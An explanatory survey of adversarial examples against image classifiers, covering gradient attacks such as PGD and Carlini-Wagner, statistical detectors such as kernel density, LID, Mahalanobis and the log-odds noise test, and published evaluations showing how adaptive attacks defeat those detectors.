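# Statistical tests for detecting adversarial examples, and k-winners-take-all activations as a defence

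## Adversarial examples and the vocabulary of detection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change could make such a network misclassify a picture, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Some of the many defences that followed use a statistical test to try to detect altered inputs. Others change the network itself, for instance the simple function that each layer applies to its values.

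### How a classifier arrives at a label

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value, and an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. Many of their experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, so each input is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger pictures and 1,000 classes, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits.

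The network passes the numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a non-linear function, called the activation function. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero: ReLU(v) = max(0, v). A layer's outputs are called its activations.

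The activations just before the final step are the features, written φ(x) for an input x. From them the network computes one score per class, the logit. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, write the logit of class y as

f_y(x) = ⟨w_y, φ(x)⟩

where w_y is a list of weights belonging to class y. The brackets mean: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the products. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. A last function, softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which serve as probabilities.

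The difference between two logits, f_z(x) − f_y(x), is the log-odds of class z against class y, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is negative when y is more probable than z. It also equals ⟨w_z − w_y, φ(x)⟩, so it changes only when the features φ(x) move along the direction w_z − w_y.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The algorithm uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes with a small change in each weight. The same calculation can instead produce the gradient with respect to the pixel values, which is the starting point for most attacks.

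### What counts as a small change

Suppose a classifier labels x correctly as y. In the definition of Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, a second input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the classifier gives x′ some label other than y, if x′ is still a valid image, and if

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The left side measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label, t.

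The subscript p selects the norm used to measure the size of the change to a picture. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm, the common choice for CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change every value in the picture by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few values if the rest of the picture barely changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, while changing one value from its minimum to its maximum gives 1.

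Neither norm matches human perception very well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this way of limiting the attacker "highly limited" but recommend it because it makes a defence's claim precise enough to refute. They also say that a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that such small changes matter because their effects add up over many input dimensions. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, and an attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn. With n = 3,072, m = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the rise is about 9.6, although no value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size changes the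 score much less because its effects mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. One gradient step of size 0.1 raised a CIFAR-10 network's error rate to 87%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

### Two ways to search for an adversarial example

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times with a smaller stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and then applies, for the ℓ∞ norm,

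xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, y is the correct label and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every value moves up or down by α. The projection Π clips any value outside the budget back to its edge. PGD aims to raise the loss as far as the budget allows, so it continues after the label flips, and the model tends to end up with high confidence in the wrong label. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients will rarely do much better.

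The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that works. In the ℓ2 version that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe, the attacker picks a target class t and minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ(x′) − fₜ(x′), −κ ).

The first term is the squared distance. The second compares the target class's logit with the largest logit among the other classes. With κ = 0, the default, this term is positive while another class has a larger logit than the target, and falls to zero once the target's logit equals the largest of the others. After that, the search can reduce the objective only by moving x′ back towards x. The constant c sets the balance between the terms. The attack rarely succeeds if c is too small and makes an unnecessarily large change if c is too large, so a binary search is used to find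 a suitable value. The changes can be very small; in one case, Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

The parameter κ controls confidence by setting how far the target class must lead before the search stops. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that default Carlini-Wagner examples generally lie close to the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie, and that high-confidence examples lie further away. A test that looks for inputs suspiciously near a boundary may therefore catch the default attack but miss the same attack with a larger κ.

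### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, gives the current official terms. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and has two main methods of attack.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against it, and sends them to the target model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked commercial classifiers run by Amazon and Google this way. With 800 queries to each classifier, they reached misclassification rates of 96% on Amazon's and 89% on Google's.

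An attacker can instead query the target model and adjust the input based on its outputs. Score-based attacks use the class scores, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues is a score-based attack that uses no gradients. It changes a square patch at a random position and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

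Query-based attacks don't need gradients, which makes them useful even to someone with white-box access. Some defences only mask gradients, making them vanish or point in arbitrary directions. This makes the gradients useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. A white-box attacker has strictly more information than a black-box one and should do better, so if PGD fails where a gradient-free attack succeeds, Carlini and colleagues treat the result as strong evidence of gradient masking.

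They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test. An existing attack with default settings was tuned on older models, so its failure on a new one may show only that it needs adjusting. The adjustment can be modest. If a defence makes random choices, for example, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the randomness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this technique, which is usually called expectation over transformation. The assumption that attackers know the defence comes from cryptography, where designers may keep a key secret but not the method.

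### Refusing an input or answering correctly

Defences are usually compared with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the resulting examples. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find, for each training image, the permitted change that gives the highest loss, and the outer problem is to choose weights that make that highest loss small. They used PGD for the inner problem. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack, was 45.8% against a 20-step white-box PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

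Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Against 7-step PGD, one network scored 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy without adversarial training. A robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

Like adversarial training, changing the activation function is meant to keep the model giving the right label under attack. One example is the k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. An attacker defeats this defence by making the model give a wrong label while staying within the perturbation budget.

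Unlike a robust classifier, a detector can reject an input without having to identify its correct label. To evade the detector, an attacker must find a single perturbation that both causes a wrong label and avoids being flagged. This seems harder than causing a wrong label alone, but the detector also rejects some clean inputs, which robust accuracy alone does not measure.

### A detector as a hypothesis test

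Most detectors are statistical hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis is that the input is clean, meaning an ordinary picture like those the model trained on. The detector reduces the input to one number, the test statistic, which should be small for clean inputs and large for adversarial ones. The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues, for instance, computes its statistic from how the log-odds shift under added noise. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the null hypothesis and flags the input.

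A detector can flag clean inputs or miss adversarial ones. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. The defender can fix this rate in advance by computing the statistic on many clean inputs and setting the threshold so that, for example, only 1% exceed it. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The defender can't fix this rate in advance because it depends on how the attacker made the inputs. A 99% detection rate against default PGD therefore doesn't show how well the detector would do against other attacks.

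Some tests check whether a whole batch of inputs contains adversarial ones. The power of such a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the batch does contain adversarial inputs. Power generally increases with batch size.

Lowering the threshold raises the true-positive and false-positive rates together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other over all thresholds, and Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting it for any defence that refuses inputs. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher statistic than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still be useless. For example, a detector that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, and everything from there on, has an AUC of 0.99,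 but it catches no attacks for a defender who can tolerate only 0.5% false positives.

The tolerable false-positive rate depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector has a 99% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million inputs, 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, or about 100 false alarms for each true one. To make false alarms only as common as true ones, the defender would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 10,000.

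Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for software that monitors computer logs for break-ins, where 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms were real. That share was still 58% when the detection rate was 70%, but it fell to about 2% when the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, even with perfect detection.

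## The first statistical detectors, 2016 to 2018

The first detectors assumed that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than ordinary inputs and so could be detected statistically. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued for this by contradiction. A classifier learns the distribution of its training data, so it would label adversarial examples correctly if they followed that distribution. It mislabels them, so they must follow a different one, and a statistical test can tell any two different distributions apart given enough samples.

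The argument has two weaknesses. A set made up entirely of mistakes does differ from a set of ordinary inputs, most of which the classifier gets right. But the argument doesn't establish how large the difference is, so a test might need an enormous sample to detect it. The argument also applies only to sets. A single mistake doesn't show that an input is adversarial, because a CIFAR-10 network with 91% accuracy mislabels about nine in every hundred ordinary test pictures.

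In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that an adversarial perturbation pushes a picture off the data manifold, the thin, curved surface that natural images are thought to occupy within the space of all possible pixel values. They reasoned that moving along this surface can change what a picture shows, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes the network's label but not what the picture shows. They and most of the other groups looked for the resulting traces in the network's activations, while Grosse and colleagues looked at the raw inputs.

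### A two-sample test and an extra class

Grosse and colleagues used a test that compares a batch of suspect inputs with a batch of training data. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions estimated from a sample of each. The test doesn't use the model's internals, so it works for any classifier. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test rejected the null hypothesis at a significance level of 0.05 in all 200 repetitions.

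On MNIST, the test needed 50 adversarial images to detect the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and 100 to detect the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters only the few pixels that most influence the output. Ten were enough for an attack on a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. Even with 500 images, the test missed a decision-tree attack that changed about one pixel per image. On a set of Android malware and a small medical dataset, it needed batches of 10 to 50 examples.

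A batch test can't identify which inputs are adversarial, and an attacker can weaken it by mixing a few adversarial inputs with many clean ones. Grosse and colleagues therefore proposed a second detector that works on single inputs. They trained a classifier, generated adversarial examples against it, labelled them all as one extra class, and trained a new classifier on the original data and these examples. If the original data has ten classes, the new classifier has eleven, and it flags any input it assigns to the eleventh.

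On MNIST, this model flagged over 99% of fast gradient sign examples and 84% of JSMA examples, and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of clean images. A model trained on JSMA examples also caught most fast gradient sign examples, but one trained on fast gradient sign examples caught fewer than 10% of JSMA examples. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that later work had broken their approach with optimisation-based attacks.

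### Density and uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues computed two scores that need no change to the classifier. The first estimates how densely the training data surround an input's features. If the network assigns x to class t, and X_t is the set of training images of that class, the score is

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over all xᵢ in X_t.

Each training image contributes nearly 1 if its features are close to those of x and nearly 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. A low total means x doesn't resemble the class the network assigned it to.

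This score can miss an input that lies near the wrong class's part of the surface without being on it. The second score is meant for such inputs when they also lie near a decision boundary. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in the network. Feinman and colleagues left dropout on at test time, ran each input through the network T = 50 times, and measured how much the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T varied:

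U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ,

where ȳ is the average output. U is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. It is zero if all 50 runs agree exactly, and it grows when switching off a few units is enough to change the answer.

Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression, which they trained on adversarial examples from several attacks, with clean and randomly perturbed images as the negatives. Its AUC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

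One of their measurements already pointed to a weakness, because the traces depended on when the attack stopped, which the attacker chooses. They ran two versions of the basic iterative method, a forerunner of PGD that starts from the original image. When the attack stopped as soon as the label flipped, 83% of the CIFAR-10 adversarial images had higher uncertainty than their originals. When it continued well past the boundary, only 4% did, although the density score fell for 99% of the images.

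### Detectors trained on the inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a neural network to learn which traces distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. They attached this small detector network to a middle layer of a trained classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the detector on equal numbers of clean images and adversarial versions of them. The detector estimates the probability that the input is adversarial.

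On CIFAR-10, the detector was over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%. Detectors trained on strong attacks tended to work on weaker ones of a similar kind, but those trained on weak attacks often failed on stronger ones.

Metzen and colleagues also attacked their own detector. Each step of their attack mixed two gradients, one that raised the classifier's loss and one that raised the detector's. When the detector's gradient had 30% or 40% of the weight, the detector's accuracy fell to near chance, while the classifier still got fewer than 30% of the images right. They then trained a new detector against this attack as the attack adapted, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every mixture they tried.

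Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, first applied principal component analysis (PCA) to one layer of an ImageNet classifier. PCA finds the directions in which data vary and orders them from most variation to least. Along the last directions, where ordinary images hardly vary, some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean. A classifier that used this difference to detect adversarial images was more than 99% accurate. Li and Li nevertheless dropped it because those directions barely affect the predicted label, so an attacker who knew of the test could erase the traces while barely weakening the attack.

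Li and Li's final detector uses statistics of each convolutional filter, a small pattern that the network slides across the picture to produce a grid of values. For each filter in a layer, they recorded the grid's minimum, maximum, and 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also used the average size of the layer's PCA coefficients, each divided by its usual spread. The input passes through a chain of support vector machines, one per layer, until one classifies it as normal. If none does, the detector labels the input adversarial.

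The chain was about 83% accurate on AlexNet and 91% on VGG-16, two standard ImageNet networks. Li and Li expected it to resist attack because an attacker could not get a usable gradient from its statistics, so in effect it relied on gradient masking. They also found that blurring an adversarial image with a 3-by-3 average often restored the correct label.

### Ten detectors under attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, including all of these methods and three further proposals. Gong and colleagues had trained a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel had looked for unusual PCA coefficients in the image itself, and Bhagoji and colleagues had given the classifier only an image's first principal components.

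Carlini and Wagner distinguished three levels of attacker knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

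They used the targeted ℓ2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack at every level. Where the attack succeeded, they judged the detector by how much larger the average perturbation had to be than for an undefended network.

To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, they merged the two into one function. Let f₁, …, f_N be the classifier's logits, and let D(x) be the detector's output, positive when it flags x. The merged function keeps the N logits and adds one more:

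G_{N+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ fⱼ(x).

As long as the largest of the first N logits is positive, G outputs the extra class exactly when the detector flags the input. An ordinary attack that makes G output one of the first N classes has therefore fooled both networks. G also keeps the new logit on roughly the same scale as the others, which matters because no value of the attack's balancing constant c works well if the loss varies by orders of magnitude.

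| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker targeting the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class of Grosse and colleagues | Flags 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, flags 70% at a 40% false-positive rate | Attack always succeeds on MNIST, with a perturbation 10% larger |
| Separate network of Gong and colleagues | Flags 98% on MNIST; the same failure on CIFAR-10 | Attack always succeeds on MNIST, with a perturbation about 10% larger |
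| Detector network of Metzen and colleagues | Flags 81% on CIFAR-10 at a 28% false-positive rate | Perturbation 34% larger, still invisible |
| Image PCA of Hendrycks and Gimpel | Works on MNIST; finds no difference on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds by leaving the later components alone |
| Reduced inputs of Bhagoji and colleagues | No separate result | Easier to fool on MNIST than an ordinary convolutional network |
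| Filter statistics of Li and Li | First stage flags 62% on MNIST at a 37% false-positive rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10 at 40% | Not needed |
| MMD test of Grosse and colleagues | Finds nothing with 100 MNIST images or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
| Kernel density of Feinman and colleagues | Works on MNIST; fails on CIFAR-10 | Perturbation 86% larger on MNIST |
| Dropout uncertainty of Feinman and colleagues | Flags 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds 98% of the time; perturbation 80% larger on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
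| Blurring by Li and Li | Undoes 80% of low-confidence examples | Perturbation no larger |

Several detectors, including the MMD test, failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. In its original MNIST experiment, the MMD test detected large, crude perturbations. The fast gradient sign method could change each pixel by 0.275 of its range, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 7.7 over 784 pixels. The stronger Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average distance of only 2.05, and the test failed to detect its examples.

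Withholding the detector's parameters didn't help much either. To simulate a limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, built a defended model on each half, and attacked one using examples made on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against the extra-class defence, with perturbations only 4% larger than it needed against undefended models.

### Why MNIST misled, and why dropout lasted longest

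MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so the border pixels of a clean image are nearly always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist almost entirely of those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical attack changes the border pixels slightly, and the image-PCA detector had picked up those changes. CIFAR-10 images have no such frame, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the clean and adversarial ones. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged.

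Kernel density, which Carlini and Wagner describe as in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, had a different problem. Earlier work had found a similar method effective on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner found that the adversarial image had a *higher* density than the original 80% of the time. Feinman and colleagues had found lower density in 92% of cases on the same dataset, but they used a weaker network and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the number of changed pixels. Because the difference in density can reverse when the network and attack change, lower density is not a general property of adversarial examples.

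Kernel density did work on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner added a term to the attack's objective that penalised low density until the image had a higher density score than half of the training data. The attack then evaded the detector, but the average perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice it.

Dropout uncertainty was the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. Their first attack used a merged function like G, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The uncertainty score depends on probabilities, which vary by orders of magnitude, so the attack could not find a good balancing constant. They then sampled several fixed networks, each with different units switched off, and minimised the sum of the ordinary attack losses over all of them. An image that gets the same wrong label from all these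 networks will very probably get it from the next random one too, so its uncertainty will be low. The method is a form of expectation over transformation.

This second attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it had to fool many networks at once. That is about as hard as making an example that transfers to an unseen network, which on CIFAR-10 takes a perturbation roughly four times the usual size. The average ℓ2 distance was 1.1, and the change was still too small to see. Dropout therefore made attacks harder but did not prevent them, and Carlini and Wagner called randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

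Their recommendations to anyone proposing a detector were:

- Test it with strong iterative attacks. Fast gradient sign and JSMA alone are not enough.
- Show that an attacker who knows the detector fails. This means building a differentiable function that is small when an image fools both classifier and detector, and running a strong attack on it.
- Report true-positive and false-positive rates, at least the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, because accuracy alone can hide a useless detector.
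- Use more than MNIST.
- Release the code, which had not happened for seven of the ten.

### Two later scores

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, replaced density with a measure of how many directions the data around a point spread out in. In a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block eight times as many. The rate of growth thus reveals the dimension. With r₁, …, r_k the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

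LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

If most neighbours are close to the outer distance r_k, the logarithms are close to zero and the LID estimate is high. Ma and colleagues expected high estimates for adversarial examples because a perturbation can move an image in any direction in pixel space, while clean images lie on a surface of much lower dimension. They computed LID at every layer, using only 100 clean images as possible neighbours, and trained a logistic regression on the estimates. On CIFAR-10, its AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.99, compared with 0.94 for the two Feinman scores combined.

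Ma and colleagues also added a LID term to the attack's objective, to test the detector against an adaptive attack as Carlini and Wagner had urged. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images in each of three datasets, but it turned out to be too weak a test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, cut the accuracy of the LID-protected CIFAR-10 model to 5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. High-confidence adversarial examples were enough to defeat the defence, even when the attacker ignored the detector. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also found LID ineffective on adversarial examples made against a different network. Ma and colleagues had used default attack settings and described their detector as a proof of concept.

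The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, goes back to measuring distance from the training data, but it takes account of how the features normally vary. Lee and colleagues modelled the features of each class c as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is

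M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

This score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction rescaled by the inverse covariance, so a deviation counts for more in directions where features vary little. The Gaussian model has some justification, since Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of the same form as softmax.

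Lee and colleagues refined the method by moving each input slightly in the direction that raises M before scoring it, which separated clean from abnormal inputs more clearly. They also computed a score at every layer and combined the scores in a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples, compared with 82.9% for LID. A version tuned only on fast gradient sign examples could also detect the three stronger attacks they tried.

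All four attacks target only the classifier, so the comparison with LID covers only attackers who don't know about the detector. Scores of this kind give little protection against an attacker who optimises against them directly.

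## The log-odds test of 2019

Kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis score all depend on where an input's features lie. Roth and colleagues at ETH Zürich measured how the features move when the defender adds random noise to the input. Their test leaves the network unchanged and needs only its logits.

Other groups had already added random noise to inputs, hoping that the network would then classify them correctly. Roth and colleagues argue that this seldom works with unstructured noise, because it recovers too few correct labels to justify the loss of accuracy on clean images. They instead measured how far the logits move under noise, and towards which class, and used the result to decide whether to trust the original label.

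### The shift, the threshold and the relabelling rule

Let y be the label that the network gives to x, and let z be any other class. The log-odds f_z(x) − f_y(x) are negative, because y has the larger logit. Adding random noise η to the pixels changes them by

g_{y,z}(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

A positive value means the noise moved the input towards z. Since each logit is a weighted sum of the features, this value equals ⟨w_z − w_y, φ(x + η) − φ(x)⟩, which measures how far the features moved along the direction that separates the two classes.

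Clean pictures shift too. A network usually becomes a little less certain under noise, so g tends to be slightly positive, and its typical size depends on the pair of classes. A noisy cat may drift towards dog more readily than towards ship. The defender therefore takes clean training pictures of class y, adds many samples of noise to each, and computes the mean μ_{y,z} and standard deviation σ_{y,z} of the resulting shifts. The score of a new input for class z is

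s_{y,z}(x) = ( average of g_{y,z}(x, η) over the noise − μ_{y,z} ) / σ_{y,z}.

The standard deviation is that of single noisy copies, but the score averages over many copies and so varies less. A score of 3 therefore does not correspond to "three sigma" in a normal distribution, and the defender has to measure the false-positive rate.

Each ordered pair of classes has its own threshold τ_{y,z}. The test flags the input if

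max over z ≠ y of { s_{y,z}(x) − τ_{y,z} } ≥ 0,

that is, if the score for at least one other class reaches its threshold. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs. Roth and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate on a held-out set while keeping false positives below 1%. They describe the test as independent of the attack, and its formula does not mention one. But the held-out set contained adversarial examples as well as clean pictures, so the thresholds were fitted partly to PGD.

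The test can also use these scores to estimate the original class. The relabelling rule picks the class z whose score s_{y,z}(x) exceeds its threshold τ_{y,z} by the most, and keeps the current label y if no other class reaches its threshold.

Roth and colleagues drew the noise from uniform, Gaussian and two-valued (Bernoulli) distributions at several magnitudes, with 256 samples for each combination. The test then took a majority vote across the combinations. Tramèr and colleagues point out that classifying one picture with ten noise sources takes thousands of passes through the network, because every noisy copy requires its own pass. Using only the best combination and fewer samples made the test about ten times faster without a large drop in performance.

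### A worked example

Suppose a network gives a picture the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship, and so labels it a cat. Over many noisy copies, the logits average 3.5, 4.0 and 0.1. Suppose clean cat pictures shift towards dog by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the threshold is 3. For simplicity, the table uses the same three values for ship, although in practice each pair of classes has its own values.

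| Class compared with cat | Log-odds without noise | Average under noise | Shift | Score | Score minus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 − 5 = −2.0 | 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 2.5 | (2.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Ship | 0 − 5 = −5.0 | 0.1 − 3.5 = −3.4 | 1.6 | (1.6 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 2.6 | −0.4 |

The dog score is over the threshold, so the test flags the picture. Dog also has the largest entry in the last column, ahead of cat at zero and ship at −0.4, so the relabelling rule changes the label to dog.

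In this example dog has the highest average noisy logit, but the test doesn't require that. If the averages had been 4.0, 3.9 and 0.0, cat would still have had the highest. The log-odds of dog against cat would have risen from −2.0 to −0.1, a shift of 1.9 and a score of 3.2, and the test would still have flagged the picture and relabelled it. This second case is closer to what Roth and colleagues observed. When they added noise to adversarial examples, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other candidate, but it generally did not become the highest.

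### What the proofs cover

Roth and colleagues prove three propositions about the attacker's problem. The first concerns an attacker who can change the features directly, within a limited distance. The log-odds of a target class z against the correct class y* change only with movement along w_z − w_{y*}. Movement at right angles to that direction only uses up the allowed distance, so an optimal attack moves the features straight along w_z − w_{y*}. The proof requires that removing the right-angled part never takes the attacker beyond the distance limit, which holds for Euclidean distance.

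The second proposition applies to any successful attack, optimal or not. If the features favoured y* before the attack and favour y after it, the change in features cannot have a negative inner product with w_y − w_{y*}. This follows from the definition of the logits.

A real attacker controls pixels and must find a pixel change that moves the features as desired. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel, and let Δφ be the desired movement in the features. The third proposition is that if the pixel change JᵀΔφ moves the features at least partly in the direction Δφ, then a small enough step along it brings them closer to the target. Roboticists use the same method to calculate how a robot's joints should turn so that its hand reaches a given place.

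Gradient attacks take nearly this step without being designed to. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is Jᵀ times its gradient with respect to the features. While the network is confident in y*, the cross-entropy loss for a target y has a feature gradient of approximately w_{y*} − w_y. Lowering this loss therefore pushes the features towards w_y − w_{y*}, the best direction by the first proposition. The match is approximate because ℓ∞ PGD keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

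The propositions explain why the test measures movement along differences between class weights. An attack has to push the features in that direction, so if noise undoes part of the push, the log-odds move back towards the original class. The abstract refers to conditions under which detection is guaranteed, but none of the three propositions concerns noise. Roth and colleagues conjecture that noise undoes part of the push because common attacks find perturbations that "overfit to specifics of x". Their evidence for this conjecture is experimental.

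### The adversarial cone

In the experiments, an adversarial perturbation moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size, and much more of the movement lay along the relevant weight difference. Noise also moved the features further along that direction when it was added to an adversarial example than when it was added to a natural picture.

Closeness to a decision boundary can't explain why the test detects adversarial examples. If they lay just across a boundary, any disturbance could push them back, so Roth and colleagues measured the distance with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest route to the nearest boundary. Adversarial examples were slightly farther away, at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27 for natural pictures. On the straight line from a natural picture to its adversarial version, the label changed 43% of the way along on average.

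That conclusion depends on the attack. PGD examples naturally end up some way past the boundary, but default Carlini-Wagner examples lie very close to it and, as Tramèr and colleagues note, usually don't withstand noise. The simple explanation may be enough for the Carlini-Wagner examples.

Roth and colleagues prefer a geometric explanation. They took planes through a natural image, with the adversarial perturbation and a random direction perpendicular to it as axes, and averaged the network's probability for the original class over many such planes. Around the adversarial example, the network gave the wrong label only in a narrow, cone-shaped region, which they call the adversarial cone, with the original class on either side.

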